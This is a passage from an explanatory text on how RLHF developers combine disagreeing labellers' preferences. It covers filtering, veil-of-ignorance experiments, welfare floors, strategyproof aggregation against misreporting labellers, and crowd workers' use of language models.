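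The harder objection to filtering is that someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and the developer sees labellers' choices but not their motives. A labeller who prefers an answer recommending long prison sentences may enjoy the thought of people suffering or may be worried about future victims. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude choices made rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes the theory internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. A filter on external preferences would also discard some that seem admirable, such as a parent's concern for a child.

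Filtering can even produce results that nobody wants. Suppose Mr A doesn't want to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Ms B read it. B would like to read it, but would like it even more if A had to. If only their preferences about their own reading count, B reads the book and A doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. The economist Amartya Sen devised this kind of case in 1970 to show that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. Chang's solution is to let people waive their rights and to give unanimous preferences priority, so that fairness is considered only when people disagree. A developer following this approach would filter labels only on comparisons where the labellers disagree.

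Developers can avoid guessing at labellers' motives by restricting what the model does instead of which labels it learns from. For example, a rule against demeaning jokes applies whatever the labellers' reasons for liking such jokes.

### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. They also argue that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. Labels would still be useful as evidence of whether an output meets a standard.

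One of their reasons is that preferences adapt to circumstances. Sen and Williams make a similar point about people under a severely oppressive regime, who may lack the courage to want freedom. Satisfying such preferences doesn't show that people are doing well. It's also unclear which preferences to satisfy when a person's preferences change, especially if the AI system helped change them.

Another reason is that adding up preferences requires comparing one person's gains with another's losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes easy. If someone avoids some inconvenience by refusing to wear a mask but makes another person severely ill, the illness matters more. But they argue that this is a moral judgement, which no formula for combining utilities can supply.

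They also argue that optimising humanity's total preferences would be computationally intractable, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartially benevolent system. These arguments concern a single powerful AI that plans for the whole world. They are much weaker as objections to using average reward to choose between two chatbot answers.

In the landlord's case, a good assistant would write a firm letter asking for the overdue rent but not invent legal threats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as promoting the user's interests within limits that protect others. This approach addresses the worry about personal rewards more directly than reweighting different people's preferences would.

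People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes, and that people can use different systems when those systems barely affect outsiders. Where there is no actual agreement, they suggest relying on norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But someone, usually the developer, then has to decide what people would have agreed to. They concede that disagreement is most dangerous when a system seriously harms people other than its users.

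Even people who think maximising average welfare is the right goal could accept some of these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a society's ultimate goals from the procedure it uses to pursue them. For instance, copyright holders might get a veto over models that copy their work because everyone would endorse the rule once they understood its advantages and disadvantages.

### Choosing a principle from behind a veil

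People who negotiate a standard will want one that suits them. The philosopher John Rawls tried to remove this self-interest with a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He thought they would protect the worst-off. Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar device, argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would maximise average utility.

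Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online experiments. Each participant joined a group of four who earned money by harvesting trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the others afterwards.

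In four of the five experiments, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off, with odds ratios of 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. The 2.6 and 2.2 come from by far the largest experiments, with about 890 recruits each, so they are probably the best guide. An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72% to 28%.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second experiment, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose money by it, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it, people who had chosen behind the veil were no more likely to keep to their choice (29%) than those who hadn't (33%).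 The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody actually lost money by keeping to their choice.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In the first experiment, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. However, participants gave these explanations after choosing, and "it was fair" is a natural way to describe a decision to help the disadvantaged, whatever prompted it. In another experiment, participants knew that the other players were computer bots, and those behind the veil still chose to help the worst-off more often than the others did. It's hard to see whom they were being fair to, so some may have been protecting themselves against ending up in a bad field.

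The wording of the principles may also have mattered. When the researchers replaced the principles' descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil had no significant effect (p = 0.21), though 235 recruits could have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

Labellers can't forget whether they own property, so a developer would have to ask them to imagine not knowing, or assign them roles with real money at stake. The experiments also offered only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people behind the veil of ignorance favoured a hybrid that maximises the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

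### The average or the worst-off

Suppose output P gives 80% of people a reward of 5 and the other 20% a reward of 0, while output Q gives everyone 3. P has the higher average reward, 4 compared with 3. A rule based only on the reward of the worst-off would favor Q, because the lowest reward is 3 under Q and 0 under P.

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues based a training method, MaxMin-RLHF, on the second rule. It learns a separate reward for each group of labellers, then trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. Taken literally, the rule is extreme, because it would rank an output that gave everyone 0.1 above output P, even though four fifths of people would lose almost all of what P gave them.

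The rule also has a technical problem. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged. But it can change which group looks worst off:

| | 80% group | 20% group | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output P | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Output Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output P, with 10 added for the 20% group | 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
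| Output Q, with 10 added for the 20% group | 3 | 13 | 5 | 3 |

The worst-off rule now chooses P, although no labeller would choose differently in any comparison. The average still favours P by exactly 1.

Shirali and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Under mild conditions, weighted sums, plus a constant, are the only ways of combining people's rewards that always give the same ranking of outputs, whatever constants are added to each person's rewards. In a weighted sum, the effect of switching from P to Q depends only on how much each person's reward changes, so the unknown constants cancel out. The result rules out the worst-off rule and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together.

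Harsanyi reached weighted sums by another route in 1955. His theorem, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise it, is that if individuals and the AI system all satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people satisfy those axioms. Shirali and colleagues do not need to assume that the system's choices satisfy them, because their argument is about what a developer can learn from the data.

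Neither result requires equal weights. Shirali and colleagues use them and say that unequal weights need strong justification, but acknowledge that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. In the example, Q wins if the smaller group has more than 40% of the total weight.

Weighted sums also depend on assumptions about scale. If the smaller group's rewards were three times as large, Q would give that group 9 and its average would rise to 4.2, ahead of P's 4. The average therefore requires a common unit for measuring people's gains, and the worst-off rule requires a common zero as well. The Bradley–Terry model bases that unit on how consistently people choose.

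A developer can set the zero point for each group's rewards by using a fixed baseline, such as a coin toss between P and Q. Relative to that baseline, P gives the larger group +1 and the smaller group −1.5, while Q gives them −1 and +1.5. The worst-off rule chooses Q, and adding 10 to the smaller group's rewards doesn't change the choice because it also raises that group's baseline by 10. Anchors like those Fang and colleagues used could also set the zero point, if "acceptable" meant the same thing to everyone.

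However, the choice of baseline can decide the result. If the current model always gives P and the developer measures changes from there, the larger group loses 2 when the model switches to Q, so the worst-off rule keeps P. Using a baseline also means that the rule favours whoever would lose most relative to it, and they may be very well off otherwise.

### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, combine the two goals by maximising average welfare while setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. They define a person's welfare as the gain over choosing at random between two outputs:

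welfare = average over prompts of (reward of A − reward of B) × (probability that the policy chooses A − ½)

Only the difference between two rewards appears in this formula, so any constant added to a person's rewards cancels out.

The table shows the effect of different floors when the policy chooses between P and Q.

| Floor | How often the policy gives P | Welfare of 80% group | Welfare of 20% group | Average welfare |
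|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | 67% | +0.33 | −0.5 | +0.17 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A floor works like extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In this example, a floor of −0.5 raises the smaller group's share of the total weight from 20% to 40%, at which point P and Q tie. A floor of 0 forces the policy to choose P or Q with equal probability. Strict floors usually reduce overall utility less when there are many prompts, because a group's gains on one prompt can offset its losses on another. The developer can set floors for individuals or for groups, and raising everyone's floor as high as possible gives the worst-off rule.

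In another version, people must accept a loss if enough others benefit. The developer picks a degree of public spirit γ between 0 and 1 and requires that, for each person,

(1 − γ) × that person's loss ≤ γ × the gain in average welfare

If γ is 0, nobody may lose anything. If it is 0.5, nobody may lose more than the average gain, and if it is 0.8, the limit is four times the average gain. The developer can then ask labellers only about their own interests and build concern for others into the rule, which avoids Wolff's problem.

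Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their methods on people's choices about who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which chatbot answer is better. The chatbot choices came from Community Alignment, for which they estimated the preferences of 2,387 people. Both standard RLHF and a policy that maximised average welfare left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. Harm limits prevented this but lowered average welfare, and lowered it more as the limits became stricter. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

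Those people may not all have unusual needs. The researchers' model of each person predicted 74.5% of that person's other choices in Community Alignment, and only 60.1% in the self-driving car data, where guessing would get 50%. A floor protects a person's estimated preferences, so a few careless clicks could make an ordinary labeller look like someone whom nearly every policy harms, and protecting them by mistake would leave everyone else worse off. The researchers also estimated how much each person's participation helped or harmed every other person. Estimates from two separate halves of the Community Alignment data correlated at only 0.39, so it is uncertain whose protection would harm others. Floors for groups should be more reliable, since they average over many people's answers.

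Standard RLHF also gives labellers weights, even if nobody chose them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF affects people's welfare exactly as if the policy picked a random labeller for each prompt and copied that person's choice. This holds if labellers compared the same mix of outputs as the deployed policy faces and the policy follows the fitted probabilities, as it does when τ = 1. The more comparisons a labeller contributes, the more often the policy in effect copies them.

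The researchers also measured how much average welfare is lost by copying a random person, when each person is equally likely to be picked and always chooses the option they prefer. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower:

| Choices about | Average welfare lost, compared with the best policy |
|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 31.0% |
| Self-driving cars | 41.8% |

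This rule inevitably causes some loss, because a policy that copies random people will side with a 20% minority a fifth of the time, even when that minority hardly cares.

### Whom the labellers represent

If the labellers are a random sample of the people affected, a policy that maximises the labellers' average welfare will be close to the best one for the whole population. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labellers, so quadrupling the number halves the bound. Adding labellers doesn't correct a skewed sample, so a pool that remains 40% landlords would still lead to the wrong policy on rent caps.

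A developer who knows each group's true share of the population can weight the labellers to match. If landlords are 40% of labellers but 10% of residents, each landlord should get a weight of 0.25 and each tenant a weight of 1.5. This reduces precision, so 1,000 labellers weighted this way are only as informative as about 730 unweighted ones. It also assumes that landlords who label AI outputs want the same things as landlords who don't, which is doubtful if labelling attracts people who need the extra income.

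Whether a pool of labellers is suitable depends on the question they are answering. Choosing labellers partly for their agreement with the company's own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, makes sense if they are there to apply the company's standards, but is a poor way to find out what the people affected by the model want. Community Alignment, with labellers in five countries, comes closer to doing that. But Wojtowicz and colleagues included only the 2,387 of more than 3,000 participants who had answered at least 20 times, so nobody else had a floor.

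Feedback from users has a different bias, because it gives more weight to people who submit feedback more often. It also leaves out people the model affects who don't use it, such as a tenant who receives a letter that the landlord wrote with the model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, to judge whether an output is harmful, developers might choose labellers whom the harm would affect most directly. They argue that these people have a stronger claim to protection and tend to know more about the harm. If most labellers don't recognise an antisemitic trope, for example, a majority vote will teach the model that it is harmless.

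Recruiting the people most affected by an issue as labellers works best when the harm falls on one group. Rent caps, for example, directly affect both tenants and landlords, so a developer must still decide how many of each to hire.

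## When a labeller gains by misreporting

Hiring the right mix of tenants and landlords helps only if they answer honestly, but the usual way of pooling comparisons can reward some of them for exaggerating.

Suppose three labellers compare every pair of four outputs. Two rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each labeller's first choice wins three comparisons, the second choice two, the third choice one and the last choice none. These wins are the points in a Borda count, and a reward fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks the outputs by their total wins.

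| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The third labeller reports B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| The other two also lie and report A, C, D, B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A comes first when all the labellers answer honestly. But if the third labeller pretends to like A least, B wins by 7 to 6. This takes only two false answers. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers gives B a reward about 0.44 higher than A's, although two of the three labellers still chose A over B. With τ = 0.1, a policy that initially produced A and B equally often would end up producing B more than 80 times as often as A.

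The last row shows what happens if the other two labellers do the same to B. A and C now tie for first place, even though all three labellers think C is worse than both A and B.

### Lying to methods built for disagreement

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of this problem in which each of k labellers answers n comparisons chosen by the developer. A labeller's reward for an output is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy or length. Each labeller wants the final policy to give them a high reward according to their true weights. A labeller who misreports picks a false set of weights and answers as a person with those weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward.

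A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the other labellers report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two methods designed for labellers with different preferences are not strategyproof. The first, by Zhong and colleagues, estimates each labeller's reward and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. The second, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

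The same lie can get a labeller their preferred output under both averaging and the worst-off rule. Suppose output A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for politeness, while B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for politeness. The first labeller cares only about accuracy, so they value A at 0.5 and B at 0.75. They pretend to dislike politeness as much as they like accuracy, which makes A appear to be worth 0 to them. The second labeller cares only about politeness in the averaging example, and gives each feature a weight of one half in the worst-off example.

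| | Output A | Output B | The method picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, honest reports | 0.5 | 0.375 | A |
| Average reward, first labeller lies | 0.25 | 0.375 | B |
| Lowest reward, honest reports | 0.5 | 0.375 | A |
| Lowest reward, first labeller lies | 0 | 0.375 | B |

Under the worst-off rule, the labeller gains by looking like the person who most needs protection.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one lying labeller can destroy almost all the value of the averaging method. Suppose ten labellers each give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while an eleventh gives A 0 and B 0.01. A is clearly the better choice. But if B contains many bullet points, which nobody cares about, the eleventh labeller can pretend to like them so much that B seems worth 11. The method then picks B, so the eleventh labeller gains 0.01 while the other ten lose 1 each.

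The lie only works if the method accepts a report that one labeller's preference is more than ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer kept all rewards between −1 and 1, the liar could at most lower A's average to 0.82 and raise B's to 0.09. But a cap would also prevent honest labellers from showing that something matters unusually much to them, as information about financial aid does to a low-income student.

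### The 1/k limit

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, one under which no labeller can gain by misreporting, can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward, where k is the number of labellers. With 40 labellers, the guarantee is at most 2.5%.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem covers voting rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

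Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this by turning an election into a training problem. Each option becomes an output with its own feature. Each labeller gives a reward of 1 to their favourite, slightly less than 1 to their second choice and almost 0 to everything else. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one labeller's preferences or only choose between two fixed outputs.

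Suppose the method follows the ranking of one labeller, who puts A first and B second, while everyone else puts B first and A last. The method produces A, which is worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, so the average reward across k labellers is about 1/k. B would have been worth nearly 1 to everyone. A method that only chooses between two fixed outputs can do even worse, since all the labellers may agree that a third output is best.

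Adding chance doesn't help. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99. Picking a labeller at random and producing their favourite gives an average reward of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give 0.99. If there are many possible outputs, a rule that chooses between two fixed ones will seldom include the shared second choice.

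Picking one of the k labellers at random reaches the limit. If rewards are never negative, each labeller has a 1/k chance of getting the output they like best, so the average reward is at least 1/k of the best achievable. No strategyproof method therefore does better than random selection in the worst case.

The worst case is unusual because it arises only when the method misses a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their own favourite. The theorem also allows labellers to rank the outputs in any order, but preferences over chatbot answers have more structure. For example, someone who likes short answers on one topic will often like them on another. The remedies that follow all narrow the problem, and none requires paying labellers to be honest.

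### Using the median

Suppose three labellers say how many paragraphs an answer should have, and their honest replies are 2, 3 and 10. The mean is 5, but the third labeller can raise it to 10 by replying 25. The median is 3, and the third labeller can't raise it, because any reply above 3 leaves it at 3 and any reply below 3 lowers it. Economists have known for decades that the median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, when each person has an ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it.

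Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt an older theorem that helps explain the difference between the median and the mean. A method is strategyproof exactly when the other labellers' reports determine each labeller's menu of possible outcomes, and an honest report gets the labeller their favourite outcome on that menu. With the median, the other two replies give the third labeller a menu of 2 to 3 paragraphs, and an honest reply of 10 gets 3, the best available. With the mean, the menu includes 10 paragraphs, but an honest reply of 10 gets only 5.

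Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method around the median, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable.) It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeller's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Work out a range of weights for each labeller that is consistent with their answers, since a limited number of answers leaves some uncertainty.
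3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Do this for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The researchers assume that a policy can set every feature independently, for instance by making answers longer without making them more formal. The best policy then raises a feature as far as it can if the median weight is positive and lowers it as far as it can if the median is negative. In effect, labellers hold a majority vote on each feature, and a labeller who wants longer answers can't do better than voting that way.

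When features conflict, lying can pay again. Return to outputs A and B, and suppose that they are the only ones available and that three labellers have these weights:

| | Accuracy | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second labeller | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third labeller | 0.6 | 1 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The medians give A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 0.45, so the method picks A. The first labeller slightly prefers B, which they value at 0.75, compared with 0.7 for A. If they claim not to care about politeness, the median weight on politeness drops to 0 and the method picks B. Helpful answers are often longer and cautious answers are often less direct, so conflicts like this are probably common in language models.

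The independence assumption also lets the method avoid the 1/k limit. In the proof of that limit, every output has its own feature, and a policy can't produce one output more often without producing another less often.

### What the median method guarantees

With d features, the guarantees have roughly this form, leaving out constants and logarithms:

gain from lying ≤ c × √(d / n)

average reward lost ≤ √(d / k) + c × k × √(d / n)

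Here c is larger when a labeller's comparisons reveal less about the relevant features. The first bound must account for every policy that a lie might lead to, while the second depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy.

The method is only approximately strategyproof because it has to estimate the weights. A labeller who slightly likes a feature may by chance give answers that suggest they dislike it, and they can prevent this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such exaggeration is harmless, since it keeps the direction of each preference and makes the method less likely to get that direction wrong.

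The second bound grows with the number of labellers, k, so the method needs a lot of data from each person. If the number of labellers doubles, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep the last term the same, so the total rises eightfold. For a dataset like Community Alignment, with 3,603 labellers and about 65 comparisons each, k × √(1/n) is about 450 with just one feature, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

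The first term is too optimistic as well. The proof relies on the median of the labellers' weights approaching the mean as more labellers join, which happens if preferences are symmetric around the mean but not if they are skewed. In the college example, where 80% of students would mildly prefer not to read about the grant, the median value of mentioning it is −1 and the mean is 1.2. Recruiting more students won't close that gap. The median method would leave the grant out, just as a standard reward model does. It limits the effect of exaggeration, but it also discounts the strong preferences of low-income students who need the information, because it can't distinguish them from labellers who are pretending to need it.

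The case for the method consists of proofs, with no test on human labellers.

### Voting question by question

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the theorem by changing what labellers decide. They treat a policy's work as a long series of questions, each a choice between two outputs. The developer estimates every labeller's feature weights, works out which output each labeller would choose on each question, and counts that choice as one vote, however strongly the labeller feels. The developer may use any fixed voting rule under which an extra vote for an output never makes that output less likely to win, and a unanimous vote always wins.

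Any such rule is strategyproof. A labeller's total reward is the sum of their rewards on the separate questions, and a false vote affects only one question, where it can only push the result away from what the labeller prefers. The trick with outputs A, B, C and D no longer works, because voting for C over A affects only that comparison and doesn't help B against A.

Majority rule is one example. Another is random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen labeller would, so an output with 70% of the votes appears 70% of the time. The developer must fix each labeller's chance of selection in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each labeller the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each labeller.

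The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule these methods out, because each question has two options and the theorem applies only to three or more. But a chatbot has an enormous number of possible answers. A developer who settled every pair by majority vote would still have to use the results to pick one answer, and they might form a Condorcet cycle. Depending on how the developer broke the cycle, labellers could again have a reason to lie.

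Ignoring the strength of preferences can also lower welfare substantially. In the college example, always mentioning the grant would raise welfare by an average of 0.6 per student compared with tossing a coin to decide. Random dictatorship would mention it only a fifth of the time and lower average welfare by 0.36 from that same baseline, and majority rule would never mention it and lower average welfare by 0.6.

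Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare. This is compatible with the argument that it always delivers at least 1/k, because the two results measure welfare from different zero points. The 1/k argument assumes that nobody's reward is below zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, which can be negative, so some people's losses can cancel other people's gains. On the four real datasets, random dictatorship's losses of 16% to 42% were large but far from this worst case.

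### When ordinary pooling is safe

Standard RLHF can itself be strategyproof, which is surprising given the example with four outputs. When τ = 1 and the policy faces the same mix of outputs as the labellers did, pooling affects welfare as if the policy copied a random labeller on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if, in addition, labellers always choose the output they prefer, pooling amounts to question-by-question voting.

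The two results are consistent because the policies behave differently. In the opening example, the policy almost always produced the output with the highest reward, so the third labeller cared only about getting B to the top. A policy that follows the fitted probabilities sometimes has to choose between A and C, or between A and D. The labeller's false answers make it choose C or D more often, and the labeller loses more from those choices than they gain when the choice is between A and B. Developers often set τ well below 1, which removes this protection.

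It also disappears if honest labellers sometimes choose the output they like less. Suppose a labeller supplies a tenth of the comparisons and prefers A to B by a reward gap of 1. They would choose A 73% of the time if they answered honestly. Choosing it every time would make a policy with τ = 1 produce A 2.7 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeller in this position always gains by exaggerating the strength of their preference. Whether always choosing the output you prefer counts as lying is debatable, but it takes influence from people who report their doubts.

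### Giving accurate labellers more weight

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) change the labellers' influence over time. They describe labellers as "selfish", but these labellers want weight in future rounds and don't directly care what the policy does.

In each round, perhaps once a week, labellers see pairs of outputs and report a probability between 0 and 1 that the first is better. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the policy and releases it. Customers' experience then reveals which output was really preferred, which Hao and Duan record as 1 or 0. Each labeller's weight changes as follows:

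new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The squared error is (report − result)², and α controls how fast the weights fall. Suppose a labeller correctly believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first output. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while an exaggerated report of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.3. With five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's recommended α is about 0.12. A labeller who kept reporting 0.7 would then finish with about three times the weight of one who kept reporting 1.

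The method also learns which labellers are more accurate. Hao and Duan prove that its average error per round approaches that of the best single labeller as the number of rounds grows, but this can be slow. With five labellers, the proof guarantees only that the average gap is at most 0.27 after 100 weekly rounds, which is a weak guarantee because someone who always reported 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25. In a simulation with five labellers, the weights came to match the order of accuracy within 100 rounds, but the researchers generated both the preferences and the correct answers at random.

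Hao and Duan's claim that the median isn't truthful differs from the earlier results because they make a different assumption about what labellers want. Their labellers want the developer to select their own report as the median, regardless of its value. If everyone else reports 0.6, a labeller who believes 0.9 will report 0.6 too. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labellers want the policy to suit them, which gives labellers no reason to copy the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think their assumption is more realistic, because people care about what a model does and not about intermediate estimates.

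If they are right, labellers can exploit weighting by accuracy. A tenant could report honestly on ordinary prompts for months to build up a large weight, then use it to push the policy towards rent caps. The tenant's weight would fall afterwards, but the tenant might think the result was worth it.

A deeper problem is that scoring labellers on accuracy assumes there is a correct answer. Hao and Duan treat a labeller's preference as a forecast of what customers will prefer. Suppose 70% of customers prefer the output that opposes rent caps. A sincere supporter of caps who reports a 10% preference for that output has an expected squared error of 0.57. After 100 rounds with the same α, a labeller who reported 70% every time would have about 90 times the supporter's weight. The supporter could keep their influence only by predicting the majority's view instead of reporting their own.

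That is fine if the developer wants a forecast, or if the question has a factual answer that becomes known later. But if labellers are there to represent people who disagree, a method like this removes the minority and treats this as learning.

### How likely labellers are to try it

The theory assumes that labellers know a lot. To bury A successfully, the third labeller had to know that the developer would pool the comparisons, that A and B were close, and that the others wouldn't retaliate. Real labellers rarely know how a developer will combine their answers, and they seldom see anyone else's. They also can't easily tell from a released chatbot whether their false answers made a difference.

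An experiment on peer assessment suggests how people behave when they do know the rule. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, had 55 students on a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University play a game with 20 positions. Each player had a number from 1 to 20, which stood for the quality of their work, and saw the numbers of four others. They ranked those four, and a Borda count combined all the rankings into a final order. An honest player would rank the four by their numbers. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own final position. Of the 55 students, 53 did so in all five rounds and the other two in four.

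The game run by Stelmakh and colleagues shows how people manipulate when asked to, not how often they would choose to. The researchers used a game instead of real homework because they expected many students to feel that cheating was wrong and to answer honestly.

The students weren't good at misreporting at first. In the first round, half of those whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the honest order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% had found a better approach, putting their closest rivals at the bottom and players far above or below them at the top. They had a lot of help, including feedback after every round, a hint after the second, and the knowledge that their opponents in the first four rounds were honest computer players. In the fifth round they played against each other without knowing what the others would do, and the researchers could not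 classify the strategies of 18 of the 55 students.

Labellers get none of this help, so they would probably resemble the first-round students more than the fourth-round ones. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who reverses their answers to steer a model still adds false data to the pool, whether or not it works.

Stelmakh and colleagues used the game to try out a test for manipulation, which checks whether players' rankings help their own positions more than chance would explain. When the test had honest rankings for comparison, it detected manipulation in the fourth round every time. Without them, it succeeded only 1% of the time. The test would be harder still to use on preference data. In the game, an honest ranking had nothing to do with the player's own number, so any connection between the two was suspicious. But a landlord's honest opinion of rent caps depends on being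 a landlord, and a test like this would flag it as manipulation.

The size of the pool matters as much as what labellers know. Suppose 1,000 labellers contribute equally to comparisons about rent caps and would otherwise split evenly. If one of them always chooses the output in favour of caps, the fitted reward gap is 0.002. With τ = 0.1, a policy that began evenly balanced would favour caps by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1. Few people would bother to lie for so small an effect, though believing that their answers matter so little may make them less careful, as the dictator games suggested.

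A group can influence the policy more than a single labeller can. If 50 of the 1,000 agree to always choose the output in favour of caps, the share rises to 52.5% and the gap to 0.10, and the policy produces arguments for caps 2.7 times as often as arguments against. Members of a group can also pool what they know about the method and test whether their efforts are working. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) expect labellers to behave strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. An and Du list resistance to manipulation by groups of realistic size with limited information among the unsolved problems for learned voting rules.

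Strategyproof methods don't necessarily prevent labellers from gaining by misreporting, because the definition covers only a labeller who lies alone. Suppose three labellers decide two proposals by majority vote. If the first proposal passes, the first labeller gains 5 and the other two lose 3 each. If the second passes, the second labeller gains 5 and the other two lose 3 each. Both proposals fail if everyone votes honestly, and neither the first nor the second labeller can gain by lying alone. But if these two labellers also vote for each other's proposals, both pass. Each of them then gains 2 overall, and the third labeller loses 6.

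Strategyproofness also does not stop people from gaining influence without lying, by answering more questions than everyone else. A developer who stores labeller IDs can cap each person's total weight and search for groups whose answers are unusually similar. That search will also flag people who sincerely agree, such as tenants who all want rent caps.

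## Paying labellers for effort and honesty

A cap on each labeller's weight limits how far a tenant can steer the model, but it doesn't stop a worker who has no interest in rent caps from rushing to finish early. Reading two long answers can take several minutes, while clicking without reading takes a second, and the developer gets the same kind of label either way. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one side pays for work whose quality it can't see and the other has to put in the effort to do it well.

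### Work passed to language models

A worker who wants to save effort can ask a language model for the answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

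Later evidence suggests that crowd workers commonly use language models to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era*, cite a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. They also surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and 31 of the 44 had expected this and taken precautions, such as warnings and attention checks, but these evidently didn't prevent it. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

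These figures cover writing tasks, so they don't measure how often labellers use chatbots to compare outputs. A worker in a hurry may find it quicker to click at random than to paste two outputs into a chatbot. But a copied choice is also harder to spot than copied writing, because the researchers mostly noticed AI-like style and unusual speed, and a choice between two outputs contains no writing whose style they could check.

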